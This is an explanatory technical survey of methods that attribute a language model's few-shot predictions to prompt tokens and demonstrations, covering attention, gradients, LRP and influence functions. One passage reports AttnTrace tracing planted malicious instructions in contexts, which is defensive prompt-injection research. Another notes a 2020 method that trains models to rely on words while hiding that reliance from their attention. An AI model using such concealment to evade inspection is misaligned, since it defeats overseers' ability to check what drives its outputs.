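Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer model, the "bar" of D2 gives half its attention to "cold" and half to itself, while the last arrow attends only to itself. In the second layer, the arrow gives 0.6 of its attention to that "bar". Mixing halves the weight from "bar" to "cold" to 0.25 and the weight from the arrow to "bar" to 0.30. "Cold" therefore gets a score of 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, although the arrow never attended to it.

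Rollout follows routes that raw weights miss, but it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, also criticise this family of methods for assuming that attention combines linearly across layers. Sinks are a more practical problem in GPT-style models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives it 0.6 of its attention in every layer, each layer moves 30% of the remaining share to it, and after 36 layers all the other tokens together keep about 0.0003%.

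### Why a weight is not an effect

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, which *Order in the Court* (2021) lists among the responses to criticism of raw weights. For one head, the corrected score is

$$S_j = a_{Tj}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that the head applies before adding its result to the residual stream. If a sink has a weight of 0.60 and a transformed vector of length 0.2, it scores 0.12. A label token with a weight of 0.20 and a vector of length 3 scores 0.60.

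Length says nothing about direction, though. The vector could favour "bar", favour "foo", or affect neither. To find out, we can compare it with the vectors $u_{\text{bar}}$ and $u_{\text{foo}}$ that the model's last matrix uses to score the two labels:

$$e_j = (u_{\text{bar}} - u_{\text{foo}})\cdot W_O v_j$$

This is the effect on the margin per unit of weight, if we ignore the rescaling that models apply before the last matrix. Multiplying it by the weight gives the head's direct effect. Here is an invented case with two heads, a sink and the "bar" of D4:

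| | Weight on sink | Weight on D4's label | Effect per unit, sink | Effect per unit, label | Direct effect, sink | Direct effect, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.030 | +0.18 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.40 | +0.015 | −0.20 |
| Together | 0.45 (average) | 0.35 (average) | | | +0.045 | −0.02 |

The sink receives the most attention on average, with the label close behind. Both have small total direct effects, and the label's counts slightly against "bar". When the effects are summed without their signs, the label's total (0.38) is about eight times the sink's. All three calculations are correct and use the same two heads. The label's signed total is tiny because head A's +0.18 and head B's −0.20 nearly cancel, so a small change to the prompt that affected only one of the heads could move the margin by much more than 0.02. Opposing heads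 like these are realistic because some heads in real models suppress the latest label.

Even a direct effect differs from the effect of removing the label. It excludes whatever later layers do with a head's output, and if the label were removed, both heads would shift the attention they gave it to other tokens.

### Attention times gradient

A gradient can include the later layers. The gradient of the margin $m$ with respect to one weight is the rate at which the margin would change if that weight rose slightly. Multiplying it by the weight gives

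$$S_j = \sum_{\ell,h} a^{\ell h}_{Tj}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a^{\ell h}_{Tj}}$$

If the two heads above were in the last layer, with nothing after them, this would reproduce the direct effects in the table.

The best-known use of this idea on few-shot prompts is by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*. For each layer, they scored the flow from position $j$ to position $i$ as

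$$I_\ell(i,j) = \Bigl|\sum_h a^{\ell h}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a^{\ell h}_{ij}}\Bigr|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, such as minus the log-probability of the right label. They used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and gave it one demonstration per class. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news stories, the type of a question and the emotion in a conversation, with 1,000 test cases each.

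They then averaged the scores over three groups of pairs: from the demonstration text to the label tokens, from the label tokens to the final position, and between all other positions. In the early layers, flow into the label tokens was strong and flow from them to the final position was weak. In the later layers, flow from the label tokens to the final position was the strongest of the three. Wang and colleagues concluded that label tokens work as "anchors" that first gather information from their demonstrations and then pass it to the prediction.

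They tested the first half of this claim by intervention, adding GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They stopped the label tokens from attending to anything before them, in either the first or the last five layers, and checked how often the predicted label stayed the same. Blocking attention in the first five layers changed the output substantially. Blocking it in the last five made hardly any difference, and neither did applying the same block to random non-label tokens. This is good evidence that, in the early layers, the label positions collect information the prediction needs.

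The evidence for the second half is weaker. For each layer, Wang and colleagues measured how well the final position's attention to a label token predicted whether the model would choose that label. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the attention is higher in a random case where the model chose the label than in one where it did not. AUC approached 0.8 in the later layers, compared with 0.5 for chance. The model therefore tends to choose labels that get more attention, but in about one comparison in five, the attention is higher in the case where it did not choose the label. In a separate experiment, they used four extra examples per class to learn a multiplier for the attention to each label in every head and layer. Average accuracy rose by 16.7%, which confirms that changing these weights can affect the answer.

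To explain a single prediction, the formula needs the signed score instead of the absolute value, which hides whether a label helped or hurt. It also needs the margin instead of the loss, because the loss refers to the right label, which may not be the one the model chose. For sizes without signs, the order of operations also matters. Wang and colleagues add up the heads before taking the absolute value, which gives D4's label 0.02 in the two-head example, whereas taking absolute values first gives 0.38. They report quite similar results for the two versions in their experiments, so cancellation on that scale may have been rare in their averages.

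### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known criticism of attention weights, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), predates all of this work on few-shot prompts. It studied classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a network that processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages those vectors, and the classifier predicts the label from the average.

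They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average correlation with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. A value of 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

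Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the review the same score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

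In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, not how those inputs relate to the original words. Using models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. Removing the largest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, but on each of the four datasets it left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases. Serrano and Smith suggest that more than one sentence often contained enough evidence on its own. The same redundancy gives D2 and D4 low leave-one-out scores.

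They also removed inputs one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose input vectors mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in over half of the test cases. They concluded that attention predicts importance, but noisily, which is a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so a trained model might never produce the alternative weights. They also rejected the premise that an explanation must be the only possible one. As *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts, they fixed the attention to be uniform and found that some datasets did not need learned attention, which makes those datasets unsuitable for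 testing it. They then trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, which was difficult, with results that depended on the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights were also less useful than the learned ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right about the alternative weights. In these classifiers, attention affects the output only through a weighted sum. If three words hold evidence of 1, 0 and 0.5 for a label, splitting the attention equally between the first two gives 0.5, and so does putting all of it on the third. With hundreds of words, many different weightings give the same sum, but that doesn't change what the original weights contributed. The poor agreement with leave-one-out is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what would have changed the answer.

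*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, unlike transformers. The uniform-attention result almost certainly doesn't carry over to few-shot prompts, because in a transformer demonstrations can affect the prediction only through attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because the BiLSTM had already mixed the words before the attention layer. In models that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose from 0.08–0.47 to 0.48–0.84. Their explanation also applies to large language models, which mix their tokens again in every layer.

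*The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a 2020 method for training models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. Low attention therefore does not prove that a model did not use a word, at least if someone had a reason to hide that use.

### Learning how much each head counts

If some heads are informative and others are not, one can measure which are which. AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in April 2025, gives every head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and learns the coefficients from removals. The score of part $i$ of the prompt is

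$$S_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\;\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in s_i} a^{\ell h}_{tj}$$

where $s_i$ is the set of tokens in the part, $Y$ is the response, and $t$ runs over the positions from which the model predicts each response token. For a one-token label, $t$ is just the last arrow, and if all the coefficients are equal, the score is average attention added up over the part's tokens.

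AT2 trains on 2,000 examples. For each one, it makes 32 random ablations, masking each token from every head with probability 1/2, and records the log-odds of the original response. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the unmasked tokens correlate as closely as possible with those log-odds. The ablations take about 64,000 forward passes in total, but each later attribution needs only a weighted sum of attention weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sum took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate linear surrogate to each prompt uses the same number of passes after 2,000 prompts with 32 runs each, or after 250 prompts with 256 runs each.

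Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested whether AT2 could trace a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to the model's written reasoning. They measured the top-$k$ drop for five parts and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as per-prompt surrogates that used a substantial number of runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

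These results show that attention weights can predict many effects of removal once the heads have the right coefficients. But the tests did not include few-shot classification, where the formula can't represent the opposite effects of different labels. Suppose a head copies whichever label it attends to. Its weight on a "bar" raises the margin for "bar", and its weight on a "foo" lowers it. AT2 multiplies both weights by the same coefficient, so D1 and D2 could get identical scores despite having opposite effects on the margin. Passages in a document count against the answer less often, so the problem would hardly show there.

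Attention sinks cause a similar problem. In the two-head example, coefficients of 0.90 and −0.40 give D4's label the correct score of −0.02, but they give the sink a score of 0.42, although its direct effect is only 0.045. If the sink is the first token of D1, D1 gets the inflated score. One remedy would be to give each head separate coefficients for labels that match the prediction, labels that don't, and all other tokens, and to train them on few-shot prompts. That version would need to be tested separately against removals.

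### When several texts share the attention

Learned coefficients don't help if the attention is spread too thinly. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) deals with contexts in which several texts would each produce the same output. Because a head's weights sum to one, these texts compete. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest weight that any of $m$ important tokens can receive from a head:

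$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\,\lambda/d}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the head's query vector, $d$ is the number of entries in it, and $\lambda$ measures how much the keys of the important tokens differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$. A head that attends to "bar" labels could then give each of four such labels a weight of at most 0.25, even if it gave the rest of the prompt no weight. A low weight on one label would reflect the number of similar demonstrations as much as that label's influence.

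AttnTrace starts from average attention and adds two steps. It scores a text $C_t$ by the average over only its $K$ most attended tokens, since the other tokens mostly add noise. It also draws $B$ random subsets of the texts, computes the scores $e(C^{(b)}, C_t)$ within each subset $C^{(b)}$, and averages them, counting zero whenever the text is absent:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b:\,C_t \in C^{(b)}} e(C^{(b)}, C_t)$$

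An important text receives a larger share of the attention when there are fewer competing texts. The defaults are five tokens and 30 subsets, each containing 40% of the texts.

Wang and colleagues planted either malicious instructions or false passages in long contexts for Llama-3.1-8B and had each method select five texts. The table gives the share of selected texts that were planted ones, as a range over three datasets for each attack:

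| Method | Planted instructions | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

AttnTrace took 6 to 44 seconds per response, and TracLLM took 96 to 645. AT2 was worse than plain average attention on all three false-passage datasets, unlike in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads differ between tasks and that competition between the passages also hurts AT2. The two sets of tests also measure different things, since a method can find planted text without predicting how much each removal changes the probability. Anyone using learned coefficients should check them on the kind of prompt they want to explain.

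The same method can give information about models whose attention is hidden. Wang and colleagues used Llama's attention to trace answers from five closed models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. Removing the five selected texts cut the success rate of planted instructions from 38–82% to at most 3%. This confirms that the selected texts mattered to the closed models too, but an explicit command to give a certain answer is likely to influence any model, whereas two models could easily differ in which demonstrations they rely on.

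Some of the default settings don't suit few-shot prompts. With four demonstrations, 40% rounds down to one, so every subset would contain a single label. The published formula also uses attention weights at the positions of the response tokens, which is one position too late for a one-token label. Because attention weights have no sign, "foo" demonstrations that made the answer less likely can still score highly.

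### Changing the attention to score the tokens

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model's attention directly. They hid three contradictory passwords in a long text and asked the model for the password. It initially answered with the first. As they added increasing amounts to the pre-softmax attention scores of the message containing the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer.

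Their method, attention bias optimisation, searches for the bonuses that make the chosen output more likely. Every token $i$ gets one number $\alpha_i$, which the method adds to its attention scores in all heads and layers. It then minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the output to explain, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The second term penalises large bonuses, so only useful tokens should keep one. The final values of $\alpha_i$ are the attribution scores.

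Zhang and colleagues compared methods by hiding a single password in irrelevant text and measuring the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the password message and the question. On Llama 2 7B, the hit ratio of attention bias optimisation was 42% with 1,000 tokens of context and 19% with 4,000. AT2, the strongest alternative at both lengths, got 21% and 7%.

Most of the decline with length is dilution, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a collapse in accuracy. The longer text contains far more irrelevant tokens, and their small scores add up. A method that gives every token the same score gets 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000. These figures give a ratio of the average relevant token's score to the average irrelevant token's. For attention bias optimisation, the ratio was about 9 at 1,000 tokens and 12 at 4,000, and for AT2 it was 3.3 and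 3.7. Both methods therefore separated relevant tokens from irrelevant ones at least as well in the longer text.

A bigger concern for attribution is that a high $\alpha_i$ means the output would become more likely if the model attended more to token $i$, even though the model may have made little use of that token in the original run. In the running example, extra attention to any "bar" label might raise the probability of "bar", including a label that played almost no part in the actual prediction. Zhang and colleagues correctly call the scores causal by construction, but the scores measure the effect of extra attention that was absent from the original run. They are better suited to correcting a model's errors. In 50 maths problems that a model got wrong by misreading a word, adding a bonus to the misread words corrected 45. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the scores can vary between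 runs, because the search may settle on different solutions.

### How much a correlation permits

The most recent evidence linking attention to examples in a prompt comes from Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. Their prompts list eight of a model's earlier outputs, each with a printed rating such as "78", and ask for an output that would get a higher one. These ratings are part of the prompt, and should not be confused with attribution scores. Kaneko and Baldwin averaged the attention from the new output to each example over all heads and layers, and computed its rank correlation with the ratings:

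| Model | Average correlation | Highest in any one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The prompts list the examples from the lowest rating to the highest, so the best example is also the closest to the new output. Position alone could produce some of the correlation, but two checks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. In the heads that tracked ratings most closely, shuffling the ratings among the examples reduced the relationship to almost nothing. Without any ratings in the prompt, the correlation on one task was 0.04, though this counts against position only if the examples stayed in the same order. When Kaneko and Baldwin halved the output of the heads that tracked ratings most closely, the link between the ratings and the changes in each example's probability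 weakened by 31–42%. Halving the output of random heads weakened it by at most 4%.

The average correlations show that, over many prompts, these models attend somewhat more to highly rated examples, but they are too weak to identify the important example in a single prompt. If both quantities roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.43 means that ranking two examples by attention gives the right order 60–65% of the time. With only eight examples, the correlation in a single prompt would have to be about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance at the 95% level.

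The correlation is also between attention and the ratings, not between attention and each example's effect on the output. Kaneko and Baldwin separately measured how the ratings correlated with changes in the examples' probabilities, and the highest correlation was 0.74, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on maths problems. For the same model, attention correlated with the ratings at 0.43. These two figures don't establish that attention tracks influence, because they are compatible with any correlation between attention and the probability changes from −0.29 to 0.93. Finding the actual value requires removing examples and comparing the effects with the attention directly.

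## Cheaper estimates: gradients, influence functions and asking the model

Removing tokens one at a time measures their influence directly, but a 40-token prompt takes 41 runs. Gradients estimate the influence of every token at once. After an ordinary run, a single backward pass through the layers computes the gradient of the margin with respect to each token's vector. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example at 0.069 seconds for the ordinary run and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The method needs access to the model's weights.

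### The effect of a very small change

Shifting the starting vector $x_t$ of token $t$ by a tiny $\delta$ changes the margin $m$ by about $g_t \cdot \delta$, where $g_t = \partial m/\partial x_t$ is the gradient.

Removing a word is a much larger change, and the two effects can differ greatly. Suppose a dial $a$ controls how much of the evidence in D2 is present, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and adds $2(1-e^{-5a})$ nats to the margin. Turning the dial from 1 to 0 would lower the margin by 1.99 nats, but the slope at $a = 1$ is only $10e^{-5}$, or about 0.07. Judged by the gradient on the full prompt, D2 would hardly seem to matter, because the evidence is already so strong that slightly less of it makes almost no difference. Gradients can also exaggerate the effect of removal, if the margin changes steeply at the full prompt but levels off as the evidence is reduced further.

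The tiny change also produces a prompt that no user could send, because a vector slightly different from the one for "cold" doesn't correspond to any word.

### Scores with and without a sign

A gradient has as many entries as the token's vector, and there are two common ways to reduce it to one number:

$$\text{gradient norm: } \lVert g_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{input times gradient: } x_t \cdot g_t$$

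Liu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a shift of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the margin by at most $\varepsilon\lVert g_t\rVert$. The opposite shift lowers it by the same amount. The gradient norm therefore measures how sensitive the margin is to a token but doesn't show which label the token supported.

Input times gradient has a sign. It estimates how far the margin would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming that the slope stayed the same all the way. A positive score means support for "bar" over "foo". Here are three tokens with invented two-entry vectors:

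| Token | Vector | Gradient | Gradient norm | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | +0.5 |
| welcome | (1, 2) | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.54 | −0.8 |
| was | (1, 1) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.85 | 0 |

The gradient norm ranks "was" highest, although, to a first approximation, shrinking that word's vector would not change the margin. Only the signed score shows that "cold" and "welcome" support different labels.

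Published scores called "input times gradient" may be signed or unsigned. Liu and colleagues use the name for a score that multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and takes the length of the result. By that formula "was" scores 0.85 and "welcome" 1.02, both positive. The dot product is more useful for a few-shot prompt, where some demonstrations support the rival label, because it keeps the sign.

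### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with changing slopes by averaging them along a path. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves every token's vector in a straight line to its actual value:

$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the dial example, this averages the slope from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ and gives 1.99, the true effect. With many tokens, the scores sum to $m(x) - m(x')$, the margin on the prompt minus the margin on the baseline.

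The baseline therefore determines what the scores explain. For text, it is usually a zero vector at every position. If the margin is 1.39 nats on the prompt and −0.90 on this baseline, the scores sum to 2.29 nats. With padding tokens as the baseline, the margin might be 0.40, and the scores would sum to 0.99 nats. Either total is hard to interpret because nobody would send either baseline as a prompt.

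A better baseline is another sensible prompt of the same length, such as one with a different sentence in D2. The scores then divide the effect of that swap among the words that changed. If only one word changed, its score is the whole effect, which two ordinary runs would have given with less computation.

The path is a bigger problem than its starting point. The midpoint between a black image and the full picture is a dimmer picture, but the midpoint between an empty prompt and a full one is a sequence of vectors that don't correspond to any words. Liu and colleagues examined this path for a sentence in which the plain gradient norm ranked "Columbia" as most important to the prediction "liberal". At 1% of the way along, the scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens, which they attribute to attention sinks. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The gradients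 near the empty prompt were large enough to dominate the average, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

Those large gradients probably come from normalisation. Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer uses it. If a vector has shrunk to 1% of its original length, the same small shift is 100 times larger relative to it, so the gradient can be up to 100 times larger. Liu and colleagues approximated the integral with 100 steps, which took about 100 times as much computation as one gradient. They also took the length of each token's result, which discards the sign and the guarantee about the sum. Their results are therefore evidence against integrated gradients as people often use it, but less clear evidence against the signed version.

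### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a bookkeeping rule. It assigns the whole margin to the final vector as "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. If a quantity $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each input $i$ to it receives a part $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, and an input that feeds several quantities adds up what it receives:

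$$R_j = \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Suppose a unit has the value 2 because its inputs contributed 3 and −1, and its relevance is 1. A proportional rule divides that relevance in the same ratio as the contributions, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. At the input layer, each token's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores for the entries of its vector. A token with a positive total supports the predicted label, and one with a negative total supports the foil.

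Versions of LRP differ in their rules for softmax and for the product of attention weights and values, which are harder to divide among inputs than simple sums. In AttnLRP, a version for transformers, the token scores need not add up exactly to the margin. A single modified backward pass can compute these scores.

Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with an older version, CP-LRP, and with plain gradients on 60 mistakes from tests of instruction following, agent tasks, maths and coding. They masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

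| Method | Average tokens masked | Mistakes removed | Share of score on top ten content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

Both versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients, which failed in two cases. Part of the advantage may come from LRP's signed scores. If the gradient scores were norms, their top tokens could include some that opposed the mistake, and masking those would make the mistake more likely. Tan and colleagues call a case "fixed" once the wrong token loses first place, but the new top token could be wrong too. They report no figure for masking random tokens, so it is unclear how easily that would have changed these predictions.

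In one case the user had asked for a travel plan without commas, and the model wrote a comma after "halls". Gradients scored "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while LRP gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas". This mainly shows that LRP's scores look more sensible to a reader. Tan and colleagues also take it as a sign that LRP is more faithful, but the masking results are better evidence for that.

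Even good scores for the prompt left some mistakes unexplained, especially in maths. After "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", for example, a small model wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The error probably lies in the calculation, so there may be no word in the prompt that caused it. On the other three benchmarks, the token scores visibly explained most of the mistakes that Tan and colleagues analysed. But they could analyse only 17% to 41% of all failures, mostly because the rest lacked a suitable foil. Deciding whether the scores explained a mistake also took judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases on three benchmarks. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding cases.

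### Jacobian Scopes

A gradient need not start from the logit of one token. Liu and colleagues start from $y$, the vector at the last position just before the model turns it into logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y/\partial x_t$ is a table of how every entry of $y$ responds to every entry of token $t$'s vector. Computing the full table takes thousands of backward passes, but its effect along one chosen direction $v$ takes only one:

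$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

The three variants differ in the choice of $v$:

| Variant | Direction | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The vector that the last matrix uses to score a chosen token | Sensitivity of that token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small shift changes the probabilities most | Sensitivity of the whole distribution |
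| Temperature Scope | The direction of $y$ itself | Sensitivity of the model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the gradient norm for one logit. Temperature Scope works because making $y$ longer without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution as a lower sampling temperature does. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for predicting number sequences, where many neighbouring answers are plausible.

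Fisher Scope finds its direction from the matrix

$$F = W^\top\bigl(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)W$$

where $W$ is the matrix that produces the logits and $p$ contains the probabilities. The direction is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. In a two-label classifier this has a simple result. If "bar" and "foo" share all the probability, $F$ reduces to $p_{\text{bar}}\,p_{\text{foo}}\,dd^\top$, where $d = u_{\text{bar}} - u_{\text{foo}}$ is the difference between the vectors that score the two labels. The chosen direction is then $d$, and Fisher Scope equals the gradient norm of the margin up to a constant. When other tokens hold a noticeable share, it is safer to set $v = d$ directly.

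Liu and colleagues tested the variants on six models with one to four billion weights, using 1,000 passages for final-word prediction and 1,000 for translation from German. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the right token's log-probability into one number. For final-word prediction with Llama-3.2 3B, the combined drop was 1.17 for Fisher and Temperature Scope, 1.16 for Semantic Scope, 1.12 for unsigned input times gradient, 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for random tokens.

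The best of the three variants matched or beat every other method in all 12 combinations of model and task. Its lead over input times gradient was small (0.03 to 0.16), and no single variant was best in every combination. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope scored 0.99 and input times gradient scored 1.17. All three variants give unsigned scores, so we couldn't tell from a high score for D3 that it favoured "foo".

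### An influence function for demonstrations

Token scores still have to be combined before they can rank demonstrations. *DETAIL* (2024) scores each demonstration as a whole by adapting influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's error on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. A few-shot prompt doesn't train the model, so the method assumes that the model processes the demonstrations as if it were fitting a small regression to them. Earlier theoretical work showed that simplified transformers with particular weights can do this.

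For each demonstration $i$, the method takes the model's internal vector $m_i$ from a middle layer at the last token before the label. In the running example, that token is the arrow. The vector at D2's arrow can contain information from "Our order arrived cold" but not from the "bar" that follows, so it represents the input without its label. It can also contain information from D1, which is how the order of the demonstrations affects the score.

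DETAIL then fits a ridge regression that predicts the labels $y_i$ from these vectors. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which matters here because a vector with 4,096 entries could fit 20 demonstrations in endless ways. The weights $\beta$ minimise

$$\sum_i (m_i\cdot\beta - y_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

With $q$ for the query and $K = \sum_i m_i m_i^\top$, the score of demonstration $i$ is

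$$I_i = n\,\bigl[(m_q\cdot\beta - y_q)\,m_q + \lambda\beta\bigr]^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[(m_i\cdot\beta - y_i)\,m_i + \lambda\beta\bigr]$$

The brackets are, up to a factor of two, the gradients of the regression's penalised error on the query and on the demonstration. Each gradient points in the direction in which its error grows fastest. If the two point in similar directions, changing the weights to fit the demonstration better also reduces the error on the query, and the score is positive. The matrix between the brackets adjusts for what the demonstrations already jointly determine.

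For example, suppose each vector is a single number, +1 for a complaint and −1 for praise. The label "bar" is coded as +1 and "foo" as −1, $\lambda = 1$, and D4 is mislabelled as "foo". Then $K = 4$ and $\beta = 2/5 = 0.4$. For a complaint query whose correct label is "bar", D1, D2 and D3 each score 0.03 and D4 scores −0.29.

Wrong labels stand out even more in a demonstration's self-influence, which the method computes by putting the demonstration in the query's place. D4 scores 2.59 because it conflicts with the pattern in the other demonstrations, which score 0.03. Self-influence reuses the vectors from the original run, so one run is enough for all the demonstrations.

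Inverting a matrix with 4,096 rows is slow, so the researchers first multiply the vectors by a random matrix that shortens them to about 1,000 entries. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the distances between points. The scores then took about 0.3 seconds, some ten times less than before, and detected wrong labels about as well. (An algebraic identity gives the same inverse from a matrix with one row per demonstration, so with 20 demonstrations the projection isn't strictly necessary.)

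### What the experiments with DETAIL establish

The researchers replaced the label words with letters from A to E, so that the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. They then removed ten of 20 demonstrations, or changed their labels to wrong ones, and measured accuracy. These are the results for Llama-2-13B:

| Task | Remove highest | Remove lowest | Remove random | Corrupt highest | Corrupt lowest |
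|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 57.0% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 38.0% | 63.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 65.5% | 83.0% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 41.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 63.5% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 20.5% | 42.0% |
| News topics | 26.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 17.5% | 56.5% |

The ranking clearly contains information, but simply picking the demonstrations that share the query's label might work as well. The formula uses the query's label, so demonstrations with that label will tend to score highest. With four news topics, 20 demonstrations include about five of each, so removing the top ten could remove every example of the right topic. Accuracy fell to 26% after that removal, about what guessing would give. A fair comparison would include the simpler rule, which needs no regression, but the paper doesn't test it.

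Another experiment avoids this problem by adding up each demonstration's scores over 20 labelled validation cases, removing the ten worst demonstrations, and testing on 120 other queries. On the subjectivity task, a seven-billion-parameter model got 74.7% right when DETAIL chose the removals, compared with 65.4% after random removals. Integrated gradients and LIME, with token scores summed over each demonstration, reached 65.8% and 66.5%. DETAIL took about 5 seconds, LIME 393 and integrated gradients 593. The pattern was similar on the other three tasks, where DETAIL's removals beat random ones by 3 to 14 points.

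To test how well self-influence detects wrong labels, the researchers corrupted four of the 20 demonstration labels in each of 100 prompts and checked the demonstrations in order of self-influence. This found the wrong labels much sooner than leave-one-out, which did little better than random checking and took about ten times as long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to leave-one-out because it measured the effect on a single query, and a wrong label can be easy to recognise yet have no effect on that query.

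The scores also helped with GPT-3.5, a closed model. The researchers computed them on the open model Vicuna-7B, kept ten of 20 demonstrations and gave those to GPT-3.5:

| Task | Chosen by DETAIL | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| News topics | 51.5% | 44.7% |

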